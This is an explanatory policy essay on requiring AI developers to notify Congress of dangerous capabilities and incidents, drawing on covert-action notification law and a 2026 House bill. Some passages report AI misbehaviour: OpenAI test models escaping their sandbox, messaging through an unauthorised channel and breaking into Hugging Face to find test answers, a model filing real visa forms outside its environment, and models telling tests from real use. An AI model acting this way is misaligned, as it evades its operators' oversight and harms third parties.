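# Notifying Legislators of Dangerous AI Capabilities and Incidents

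## What it means to notify legislators, and the AI events that raised the question

Notifying a legislature means telling it, or named members of it, about something when it happens, without waiting for them to ask. American law requires the president to do this for covert action, meaning government operations to influence events abroad while hiding the government's role. No general rule requires the same for artificial intelligence, so a company can learn that its AI model could help someone build a biological weapon, or that the model has broken into another firm's computers, without anyone having to tell Congress.

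In many cases, companies don't have to tell regulators either. In *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) reviewed existing law for Reuters and found disclosure rules triggered by particular consequences. Public companies must disclose cyber incidents that matter to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people whose personal data was exposed in a breach. A company that sees alarming behaviour in its own tests, with no breach, no harm to consumers and no effect on investors, may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly.

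The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Several laws set the threshold at training that used more than 10^26 computing operations. The few companies that train these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, are called developers.

### Why the developer usually knows first

Training gives a model general skill, and the developer then has to test the model to find out what it can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical report of more than 240 pages, describes the process in detail. Staff save copies of the model during training and test them for each kind of grave harm. In biology, experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and "uplift trials" measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. In hacking, testers give the model software to break into. Some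 tests use a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because testers learn little about what a model could have answered when it refuses.

Outsiders also test models, though in the cases described here they had access only because the developers allowed it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to external testers, including government organisations. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before public release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated older agreements, according to Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These evaluations are voluntary, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had more access than most. Its staff studied the most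 capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public facts about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

Without such an invitation, a model that the company uses only on its own premises is nearly invisible to officials. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that when a model is public, users report problems, researchers probe it, journalists write about it, and competitors study it. An internal model gets none of this outside scrutiny, so officials cannot reliably establish that it exists, let alone what it can do. Oversight would get them this information, but they would need the information first in order to impose the oversight.

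Companies also use internal models for some of their most sensitive work. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list AI research, generating training data and safety research among these models' tasks, and warn that a misaligned or compromised model could corrupt the training of its successors. Of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the point in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and some interviewees pointed to commercial pressure to release such models.

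Even if a developer is the first to know about a model's dangerous capabilities, it may not know about all of them. People often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system is in use, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and no established method gives high confidence about how bad a model's worst case could be. Testing has also become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this means that a dangerous capability could go unnoticed in testing. A duty to report what the developer knows would therefore not cover capabilities that its tests missed.

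### Capabilities, incidents and near misses

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause grave harm, whether or not it has done so. An incident is an event that has happened, such as a model entering an outside system or a thief stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not.

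In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave "incident" and "near miss" narrower official meanings in a set of voluntary practices. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes these definitions. A "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator put in place, even if nobody outside the developer is affected. If an attacker tricked the model into the action, the agencies do not treat it as primarily a control incident. A control near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

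Hoefer gives a small example. Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed a total of 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Although this did not resemble an ordinary cyberattack, the model had left the environment its operator set up and acted on a live government process.

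Notifying legislators of a dangerous AI capability differs from notifying them of an incident. An incident has a date and usually a victim, and investigators can establish what happened. Experts have to judge from tests whether a system has a capability, and other experts may disagree. The capability can also develop over weeks, with no single moment when it appeared. But news of it may be the only warning legislators get before harm occurs.

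### What counts as notification

Developers share information with outsiders in many ways that are not notification. They answer requests, such as a letter from a committee or a call to testify, but this works only if the committee already knows enough to ask. They also publish information, as Anthropic did with its system card, but the company chooses when and in what form to publish, and anyone can read the result, including hostile governments.

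Leading AI developers also tell one another about dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 these firms signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", which include weapons-related knowledge, offensive hacking and model autonomy. They have no general duty to tell Congress about such capabilities.

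The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the three activities in its title. Information sharing is continuous, runs in all directions and depends on trust. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a designated authority after an event that meets a set definition, and is usually required by law. Incident response means containing the damage. The Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing, arguing that a broad mandatory duty would bury serious reports under trivial ones. Its members are the companies that would have to file the reports, so its advice calls for some caution, but the concern about volume is fair.

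A duty to notify legislators of dangerous capabilities would not fit neatly into the Forum's scheme. It would have the legal force of incident reporting but could apply before any incident occurred.

Voluntary briefings are the hardest thing to distinguish from notification. In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave staff of the House Homeland Security Committee a classified briefing on their new hacking-capable models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. A committee aide called the meetings "proactive engagement", and Anthropic said that it briefed congressional staff regularly. The meetings gave Congress information, but the companies had no duty to hold them. A company that briefs voluntarily can decide when to do so, whom to meet and what to leave out, and a less forthcoming company can choose not to brief at all.

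### Congress as a recipient

A regulator with the right powers can act on a notice at once by demanding records, restricting a product or ordering a company to stop. Congress can pass laws, grant or withhold money, and summon people to explain themselves at public hearings, but it cannot order a model switched off. Most of what it can do also takes a majority and considerable time, so a single member holding a secret notice has little formal power to act on it alone.

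The response to the Hugging Face break-in, described below, shows this division of labour. In the same week, two members of the House introduced a "kill switch" bill that would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Lieu, one of the two sponsors, also pointed out that the Commerce Department, another part of the executive branch, had already used export-control powers to restrict access to two newer Anthropic models.

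Congress can create legal powers that do not yet exist. In September 2026, OpenAI asked it for mandatory national rules, including incident reporting and evaluation of models before deployment, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. An agency can enforce such rules only if Congress has given it the authority. Congress also oversees the agencies, which matters if one receives a warning and does not act on it.

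The new federal channels currently all lead to the executive branch. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. Congress would learn of a disclosure if executive branch officials or the company chose to share it.

It is also unclear whether Congress could use what it learned. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a mechanism for receiving reports does not by itself provide the capacity to act on them. After another briefing that spring, where presenters showed members AI models with their safeguards removed, Representative Andy Ogles told reporters that "Congress is light years behind".

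### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic saw early signs in training that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting its staff use the model widely. Internal use began on 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced the model.

In testing, the model found and exploited flaws in widely used software that its makers did not know about, nearly always without human guidance. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, reported thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system with a reputation for security. The same skill can be used to repair software or to attack it. Anthropic decided against general release and gave access, for defensive work only, to eleven partner organisations,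 including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software.

Anthropic disclosed some troubling actions by early internal versions of the model, but it held the model back because of what the model could do, not because of any incident. The company noted in the system card that even its own safety policy had not required this.

Anthropic wrote in April that it had been discussing the model with American officials. Congress learned about it piecemeal. Committee staff received a classified briefing, and in May the company gave members of the House Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee heard about it from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*.

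### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026, the company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models on its site and had told law enforcement. It did not know whose model was responsible.

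Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. The company had been testing several models for hacking ability, with safeguards reduced to measure the most they could do. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. The test environment had controls to keep the models off the internet, but the models got out through flaws in OpenAI's own systems, exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. No one directed them to do this. Many of the agents already had an answer that would have passed, but carried on because they misjudged how OpenAI would grade it.

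OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's fuller account, calls the incident a "warning shot". It also casts some doubt on the idea that developers know first. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI's security staff traced it to their own models. Yet in late May one OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message channel and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. Any duty that begins when "the developer" learns of something will therefore have to specify whose knowledge counts.

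The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the episode would raise questions about disclosure standards. For Congress, the question is whether the law should require someone to notify it of such events and, if so, who must give notice, what should trigger it, how soon it is due and which members should receive it.

People who favour a duty to notify legislators want secrecy, timeliness and accountability from it, but these goals conflict. A notice about a model like Mythos might describe unrepaired flaws, and a leak would help the attackers it warned about. Early notice gives legislators time to act, but early reports lack detail. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face could not name the model or its maker. Accountability requires legislators to use what they learn, such as by questioning the company or pressing an agency to act, but a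 member sworn to secrecy about a danger cannot tell voters, or most other members, why a new law is needed.

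## How American law came to require notice of covert action

Congress has faced this conflict between secrecy, timeliness and accountability before, with the nuclear and intelligence agencies. Between 1946 and 2010 it passed five main statutes on how the executive branch must keep its committees informed of secret work, three of them after learning that officials had withheld information from it. These statutes are the closest American model for a duty to notify legislators about AI, but an imperfect one, because nearly all of their requirements apply to the government and not to private companies.

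### An idea from atomic energy

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives to oversee the new Atomic Energy Commission, and required the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" about the Commission's activities. Senators later borrowed the phrase for intelligence oversight. In its 1980 report on the *Intelligence Oversight Act*, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence interpreted the phrase as an "affirmative duty" for agency heads to volunteer information, not just answer questions, about their major policies and activities in as much detail as the committee requires.

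Another part of the 1946 Act put inventors in a position closer to that of an AI developer. Anyone who made a discovery useful for producing fissionable material, or for using atomic energy in a weapon, had to send the Commission a complete description of it. The description was due within 60 days after the inventor completed the work or first had reason to believe it had such a use, whichever came later. Inventors who had already described the discovery in a patent application did not have to report it separately. The Act also barred patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material, but inventors who reported their work could apply to the Commission for compensation or an award.

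Private individuals therefore had a legal duty to report a dangerous capability to the Commission before anyone had used it. Legislators could learn of the discovery only through that agency.

The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* counts the joint committee among the most powerful in congressional history. The committee lasted until 1977. Congress then transferred the duty to the Secretary of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, requiring both to keep the committees responsible for their work fully and currently informed.

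### From Hughes-Ryan to the 2010 amendments

For its first 25 years, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) told Congress very little, and few members asked. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's own history, *Legislative Oversight of Intelligence Activities* (1994), the agency dealt mainly with the chairs and senior minority members of the committees that handled the defence budget, and with one or two staff members on each. In the mid-1970s the press reported that the CIA had run covert programmes involving attempts to assassinate foreign leaders, and that intelligence agencies had collected information on Americans' political activities.

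Congress responded in December 1974 with the Hughes-Ryan Amendment. It barred the CIA from spending money on any foreign operation not intended solely to gather intelligence until the president found the operation important to national security and reported its description and scope "in a timely fashion" to the appropriate committees. The president now had to decide on each operation personally, and Congress's control of funding backed the reporting duty.

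At first the armed services, foreign affairs and appropriations committees of each chamber received these reports, six committees in all. The Senate created an intelligence committee in 1976 and the House created one in 1977. President Jimmy Carter's administration accepted that both should receive the reports too, which brought the total to eight. In 1978 Carter issued the first binding order that agencies keep the two intelligence committees fully and currently informed. A Senate resolution had asked for this earlier, but it had no legal force.

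The Carter administration wanted notice of covert action to go to fewer recipients, and the intelligence committees wanted to receive it in advance, which the administration initially opposed. In April 1980, while they were negotiating, Carter sent a secret mission to rescue American hostages in Iran. It failed, and the committees heard about it only afterwards. Many members sympathised with his wish for secrecy, but Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, did not. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, he suggested telling a smaller group next time, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

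The Intelligence Oversight Act, passed that October, gave each side part of what it wanted. The administration now had to report covert action to two committees instead of eight, and could limit notice of the most sensitive operations to eight congressional leaders. In exchange, the committees got broader and earlier notice. Hughes-Ryan had covered only CIA operations, but the new act covered every agency's intelligence activities, including "significant anticipated" ones, so agencies normally had to give notice of a covert action before it began. They also had to report illegal activities and significant intelligence failures.

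Telling Congress about a covert operation at the start did not guarantee that it would hear about later changes. In 1984 the leaders of the Senate committee rebuked CIA director William Casey for not telling them that the agency had helped mine a harbour in Nicaragua. Casey then agreed informally to send the committees written notice of significant changes to operations they already knew about. A duty to notify legislators about AI would raise the same problem if a model became more capable after its developer had filed the first notice.

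The next rewrite of the law followed the Iran-Contra affair. President Ronald Reagan had approved arms sales to Iran, and the committees learned of it only ten months later. In December 1986 the Justice Department's *Memorandum Opinion for the Attorney General* (1986) defended the delay, arguing that "in a timely fashion" let a president wait at least until disclosure would no longer threaten the operation's success. In response, members of both chambers introduced bills requiring notice within 48 hours, without exception. The Senate passed one in 1988 by 71 to 19, but the House took no action.

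President George H. W. Bush vetoed the first attempt at a broader rewrite in 1990 because the bill would have counted a "request" to a foreign government or private citizen to carry out a covert action as covert action itself. In his veto message, Bush objected that this would regulate the president's diplomacy (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). Congress removed the provision, and he signed a revised bill in August 1991.

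The 1991 law tightened the rules on presidential approvals, which had to be in writing, had to name the agencies taking part, and could not cover operations that had already happened. Congress made Casey's informal promise a legal requirement. It also defined covert action in statute for the first time (Congressional Research Service, 2008). But it left the rule on late notice as it was, and Bush wrote in his signing statement that he was pleased the rule had not changed in substance (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991).

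In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee tried to take away the president's power to limit notice to eight leaders. Its bill would have let the intelligence committees write their own procedures for sensitive notices. The White House threatened a veto, and the House eventually accepted a milder Senate version, which became law in 2010. The president kept the power but had to give written reasons for using it, provide the other committee members with a general description, and revisit the decision after 180 days.

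### What the law now requires

The current rules are in Title 50 of the U.S. Code. Section 3091, *General congressional oversight provisions*, requires the president to ensure that the intelligence committees are fully and currently informed of American intelligence activities and that any illegal ones are reported promptly. The director of national intelligence and the heads of the agencies involved must likewise volunteer information, and must hand over material that either committee requests, including the legal basis for an activity.

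Most of this concerns ordinary intelligence work. The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* (section 3092) requires an agency's report of a significant planned activity or a significant failure to be in writing, state the relevant facts concisely and explain why they matter. The same requirements would suit an AI notice well, since a committee may not be able to tell from a test result alone whether to worry.

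The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2019) describes the internal directive that implements section 3092. Each agency decides which of its activities are reportable, and then generally has 14 days to notify Congress. An agency that takes three months to decide that an activity is reportable can therefore still meet the deadline.

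It can also be unclear whether the law covers an event. In 2012 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigated possible hacking of CIA director David Petraeus's email and uncovered an affair, over which he resigned. The intelligence committees had received no notice before the public announcement, and Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, called for an investigation into why the FBI had not told them. Whether the FBI should have done so depended partly on whether this was an "intelligence activity", according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications*. An agency that discovered a dangerous capability in a company's AI model would face similar doubt, because the model would not be the agency's own activity.

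The duties of agency heads also apply only as far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and other exceptionally sensitive matters. In 1980 the Senate committee expected officials to withhold details on this ground only in extremely rare circumstances. Under Section 3091, officials also cannot justify withholding information by arguing that telling the committees would in itself be an unauthorised disclosure.

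Section 3093 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, sets stricter rules for covert action. The president must first sign a finding, the written decision that authorises the operation. In it, the president must determine that the operation is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must name every agency that will fund the operation or take a significant part in it, and state whether the president expects outsiders, such as a private group, to do either. It cannot authorise anything that would violate the Constitution or a federal statute.

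If there is no time to write a finding, someone must record the president's decision as it is made and turn the record into a written finding within 48 hours. This deadline governs paperwork inside the executive branch. The 48-hour bills of the 1980s included a deadline for telling the committees, which Congress never enacted.

The law gives agencies a practical reason to comply, because they cannot spend money on a covert action until the president issues the finding. An AI developer needs no comparable permission to spend its own money on training a model, so a duty on developers would have to rely on some other penalty.

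Once an operation is under way, the president must also notify the committees in writing of any significant change or significant new undertaking. Since 2010 the law has listed factors for judging whether an undertaking is significant, including the risk of loss of life, the need for new legal authority, the cost, and the risk of serious diplomatic damage if the operation leaked. Agencies also have to report significant failures.

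### The Gang of Eight and "timely" notice

The law allows three ways of informing Congress of a finding. Normally the president reports it in writing to both intelligence committees as soon as possible after approving it and before the operation starts.

The president may instead limit the report to a few congressional leaders after determining that this is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". They are the chair and ranking member of each intelligence committee, the Speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. A ranking member is the most senior member of the minority party on a committee, so the group normally has four members from each party. People in Washington call it the Gang of Eight. The statute does not use this name, and it allows the president to include other congressional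 leaders.

The president must still notify the Gang of Eight before the operation begins. When Congress created the arrangement in 1980, the Senate committee argued that it would preserve secrecy while letting the president consult experienced legislators and share the burden of difficult decisions. In 1991, House and Senate negotiators wrote that presidents should use it only for operations of such "extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life" that as few people as possible should know. They also expected the executive branch to restrict knowledge among its own officials to the same degree, but neither expectation is in the text of the statute.

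Since 2010 the president has also had to tell the rest of the two committees that the leaders have received a notice, and give them a general description of it, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. Within 180 days the president must either open the finding to every committee member or explain in writing why access should stay limited. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* describes that explanation as going to all committee members, but under the U.S. Code it goes only to the leaders who already know, so the other members never see the reasons for the restriction. The president can renew the restriction every 180 days, any number of times.

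The statute does not prohibit the eight leaders from telling their colleagues. When the Senate debated the 1980 act, Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill, explained that the full committees would learn of an operation when the leaders thought it appropriate. He expected the committees to write procedures for this. The committees' published rules contain none, according to the Congressional Research Service, and members of Congress reported that the executive branch had insisted on whatever procedures did exist.

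In the last case, the president tells nobody in Congress beforehand, and must then fully inform both intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the lack of prior notice. In section 3093, the phrase now applies only to this case, so it does not give the president extra time to inform the Gang of Eight. The Congressional Research Service's 2019 report blurs this point by applying the phrase to Gang of Eight notices. A president who skips prior notice also cannot tell only the eight leaders afterwards.

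The usual argument for allowing late notice is that an emergency may leave no time to notify Congress first. William Colby, a former CIA director, gave senators the example in 1980 of a cable that arrives in the middle of the night, offers an important opportunity and needs a reply within three hours. He thought it would be a mistake to lose the opportunity just because nobody could reach the committee. His example justifies a delay of hours, or perhaps a day or two, but not the Justice Department's broader reading, under which the delay could last as long as the operation needed secrecy.

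The statute requires "timely" notice but still doesn't specify a number of days, and Congress and the president never settled how soon that means. In 1989 Bush promised notice "within a few days" but claimed a constitutional right to wait longer. The 1991 negotiators took "timely" to mean within a few days, as he had promised, but denied that the Constitution let him wait longer.

### A duty to inform, with no veto

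Under Section 3091, these reporting rules do not require the intelligence committees to approve a covert action before it starts. This goes back to Senator Howard Baker, who insisted during the 1976 debate on creating the Senate committee that advance notice should mean consultation and not consent.

Members can still influence covert action by objecting, and a president may hesitate to proceed if senior members of both parties are opposed. Stansfield Turner, who directed the CIA under Carter, told the Senate committee that its reviews had changed how the agency carried out covert actions and that the effect was "absolutely" beneficial. Colby, another former CIA director, thought early discussion helped the executive branch avoid a public repudiation later.

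Congress can also withhold money, as it did in 1975 when it ended funding for a secret operation in Angola. But the money for a new covert action generally comes from a CIA contingency fund that Congress has already filled. The committees can refuse money when the agency asks them to replenish the fund, usually once a year. By then an operation may be well advanced, and if only the Gang of Eight know about it, they have to either persuade colleagues to cut the money without explaining why or decide to tell them the reason.

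This funding power would be much weaker against an AI company. Congress pays for the CIA's operations but not for most of a developer's research, so it could not stop a dangerous model by refusing to fund it.

### The Gang of Four

A still smaller group, the Gang of Four, exists by custom. It consists of the chair and ranking member of each intelligence committee, without the party leaders. Intelligence agencies brief its members on especially sensitive work other than covert action, mostly intelligence collection programmes. These briefings are usually oral, and participants take no notes.

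No statute creates the Gang of Four, and the Congressional Research Service found no mention of it in the rules of either committee. The practice is older than the committees. It survived the reforms of the 1970s because committee leaders accepted it. Bayh recalled hearing some things from the president that the president did not tell the rest of the committee, and suggesting to Barry Goldwater, the vice chair, that "we keep it to ourselves".

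Officials cite the "due regard" exception as the legal basis for Gang of Four briefings. James Clapper, a former director of national intelligence, argued that the exception gave him some latitude in how he told the committees about extremely sensitive matters, but not in whether he told them. Some critics consider the briefings unlawful because Congress never authorised them. A president who uses the Gang of Eight must give written reasons for restricting notice and revisit the restriction, but the statute does not impose those requirements on Gang of Four briefings.

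Voluntary AI briefings for a few committee leaders could become the same kind of custom, with no agreed date for telling anyone else in Congress.

### Other duties to notify Congress

Congress has imposed separate duties for military action and computer security, generally with fixed deadlines.

| What has happened | Who gives notice | Who receives it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president has sent armed forces into hostilities without a declaration of war (War Powers Resolution, 1973) | The president | The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate | 48 hours |
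| The military has carried out a sensitive cyber operation (10 U.S.C. 395) | The secretary of defense | The armed services and appropriations committees | 48 hours |
| A federal agency has suffered a major information security incident (Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014) | The agency | Several House and Senate committees | 7 days after the agency has a reasonable basis to conclude that a major incident has occurred |

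The War Powers Resolution goes further than the covert action rules by attaching a deadline to the president's report. The president must generally withdraw the forces after 60 days unless Congress authorises the action, with up to 30 more days if a safe withdrawal requires it. Presidents of both parties have disputed whether parts of the resolution are constitutional, but it shows that Congress can write a notice requirement that sets a deadline for a decision as well as informing members.

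The cyber operations rule fills part of a gap in the covert action law. Traditional military activities do not count as covert action, even when they are secret, so they require neither a finding nor advance notice to the intelligence committees. The defense secretary must instead notify the armed services and appropriations committees within 48 hours after a sensitive cyber operation, and immediately if someone discloses one without authorisation. According to the Congressional Research Service, similar 48-hour rules apply to the use of a cyber weapon and to military operations to kill or capture particular people.

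Exemptions like this can let agencies choose which rules they follow. In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee complained that the Pentagon was labelling secret intelligence gathering as preparation for military operations, sometimes when it had only a remote connection to any actual operation. The activity then often escaped oversight by the intelligence committees, while the defence committees lacked jurisdiction over it. Several committees could similarly claim jurisdiction over a dangerous AI model, since it might involve commerce, cybersecurity and defence at once.

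Of these rules, the information security rule is the closest to a duty to report AI incidents. The covert action and cyber operations rules cover things the government has decided to do, whereas an agency may not know about a break-in until well after it has started. The agency's seven days to notify Congress therefore start when it has good reason to think a major incident has occurred. The White House's budget office defines which incidents are major. If OpenAI's models had broken into a federal agency's systems instead of Hugging Face's, and the damage had met that definition, the agency would have had to tell Congress within a week. This law would not have required OpenAI to tell Congress.

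### Britain and Germany

Other democracies also give secret information to small groups of legislators, but they differ on whether the government must volunteer it or can wait to be asked. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which has nine members drawn from both Houses of Parliament, relies mainly on requests. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the intelligence agencies must provide the information it requests unless a minister decides to withhold it. The committee can generally examine a particular operation only if it is over and is of significant national interest, although the prime minister can ask the committee to look at others and the agencies can volunteer information. The Act does not require advance notice of operations. Germany's parliamentary control panel, which the Bundestag elects from among its members, is closer to the American model. The federal government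 must inform the panel, without waiting for a request, about the intelligence services' general activities and about events of particular significance. The government may refuse on limited grounds, such as protecting sources or the confidentiality of its core decision-making, and must explain its refusal. The German law, like the American rule on late notice of covert action, sets no deadline in hours or days.

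## The case for fast, confidential notice to named leaders of Congress

One way to design a duty of notice for AI is to copy the Gang of Eight arrangement and inform a few congressional leaders quickly and privately. The clearest example is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in June 2026. The bill would require developers to report dangerous capabilities and incidents to the Secretary of Commerce, who would then have to inform ten office-holders in Congress. Moran described it as an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026).

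The bill, H.R. 9477, was introduced on 25 June (GovInfo, 2026) and referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (LegiScan, 2026). Moran was its only sponsor until two California Democrats, George Whitesides and Sara Jacobs, joined him in August, about a month after the Hugging Face break-in became public. The bill tracker PolicyRisk listed no roll call votes as of late August. If both chambers have not passed the bill when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

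Moran kept the bill narrow on purpose. Earlier that month, two other members had released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which also contains a reporting duty but would override state laws on AI development for three years. Moran told Reuters that a more targeted bill might win bipartisan support and become law sooner, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. PYMNTS also reported that Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, thought its narrower scope might improve its chances. He told Reuters that no AI legislation had had much of a chance, but that the public increasingly wanted action.

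### From the developer to the Commerce Department

Developers would have no duties under the bill until the Secretary wrote regulations, which would be due within 180 days of the bill becoming law. After consulting companies, academics and security experts, the Secretary would set thresholds and designate the covered models and developers. Several AI laws base their thresholds on the number of computing operations used in training, but the Moran bill lets the Secretary choose the measure. The Secretary must give particular weight to whether a model has the capabilities that developers would have to report. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model, for example by training it further, could also become a covered developer.

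A developer does not have to report on a model until Commerce has designated it, but Commerce may not know that an internal model exists until the developer reports on it. For example, OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The Secretary could avoid this problem by designating whole classes of models in advance, such as every model that scores above a certain level on a hacking test, whether or not it is released. The bill seems to allow this but does not require it.

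Once a model is covered, its developer must report within seven days after it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. Reportable activity includes dangerous capabilities, incidents and some near misses. The Secretary must require faster reporting if the risk of serious harm is imminent or ongoing. The developer must describe what happened, when it found out, the suspected cause and what the event could mean for national security or public safety, as far as it knows at the time. It sends supplemental reports as it learns more, so uncertainty about the cause does not justify delaying the first report.

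Congress cannot withhold funding from a private company as it can from an agency, so the Moran bill relies on fines. After a hearing, the Secretary could impose up to $2 million for a violation, and each further day would count as a separate offence. Filing a report a week late could cost a developer up to $14 million, and withholding one for a year could cost up to $730 million. The Secretary could also issue subpoenas, inspect records and order a developer to produce omitted material, but would need the Attorney General to sue to collect an unpaid fine. The reports would be exempt from public-records laws, and the bill restricts how governments and litigants could use them against the company that filed them.

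### From Commerce to ten office-holders

If a report presents "an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm", the Secretary must inform Congress within 48 hours of receiving it. The limit for other reports is apparently meant to be 30 days, but the 30-day rule applies to reports submitted under "paragraph (2)", which in that part of the bill covers only supplemental reports. PolicyRisk reads it this way too. Under the literal wording, the Secretary would never have to tell Congress about a developer's first report of a danger that did not present such a risk. Moran probably did not intend this, and changing a few words would fix it.

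The bill also only requires the Secretary to "inform" the recipients of each report. It does not require the Secretary to hand the report over, put anything in writing or explain why the matter is important, as intelligence agencies must do when they report a significant failure.

Six of the ten recipients are also members of the Gang of Eight.

| Office-holders | Gang of Eight | Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|
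| Speaker and minority leader of the House; majority and minority leaders of the Senate | Yes | Yes |
| Chairs of the two intelligence committees | Yes | Yes |
| Senior minority members of the two intelligence committees | Yes | No |
| Chairs of the House committees on Science, Space, and Technology and on Energy and Commerce | No | Yes |
| Chairs of the Senate committees on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and on Energy and Natural Resources | No | Yes |
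| Places held by the minority party in each chamber | 4 of 8 | 2 of 10 |

Adding the four chairs makes sense because their committees deal with technology, commerce and energy, so they are better placed than the intelligence committees to turn a warning into legislation. It is harder to explain why the list omits the House Homeland Security Committee, whose staff received the classified briefings on hacking-capable models in spring 2026, and the armed services committees, which already receive notice of sensitive military cyber operations.

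The larger change is the loss of balance between the parties. Moran names six committee chairs and no ranking members, so the only minority recipients are the two party leaders, who also have a whole chamber's business to handle. Republicans hold both chambers in the current Congress, so eight of the ten recipients would belong to the president's party. Adding the six ranking members would make an evenly split group of sixteen. That is twice the size of the Gang of Eight, and each added recipient makes a leak somewhat more likely. Congress could keep a balanced group to eight or ten by dropping some of the chairs.

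The bill also lacks the rules Congress added to the covert action law in 2010, so nobody would have to tell other committee members that a notice existed, or reconsider after 180 days whether those members should see it.

### Why tell a few leaders in private

The argument for such a law starts from the fact that AI companies know more about their models than outsiders do. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (2026) that the most dangerous models are the ones companies are still training and testing, not the ones the public uses. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face incident, but only at OpenAI's discretion, on its timeline and within limits it set. Carson concludes that reporting must be mandatory. However, he also wants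 the public to have far more insight into these companies, which a private notice to ten people would not provide.

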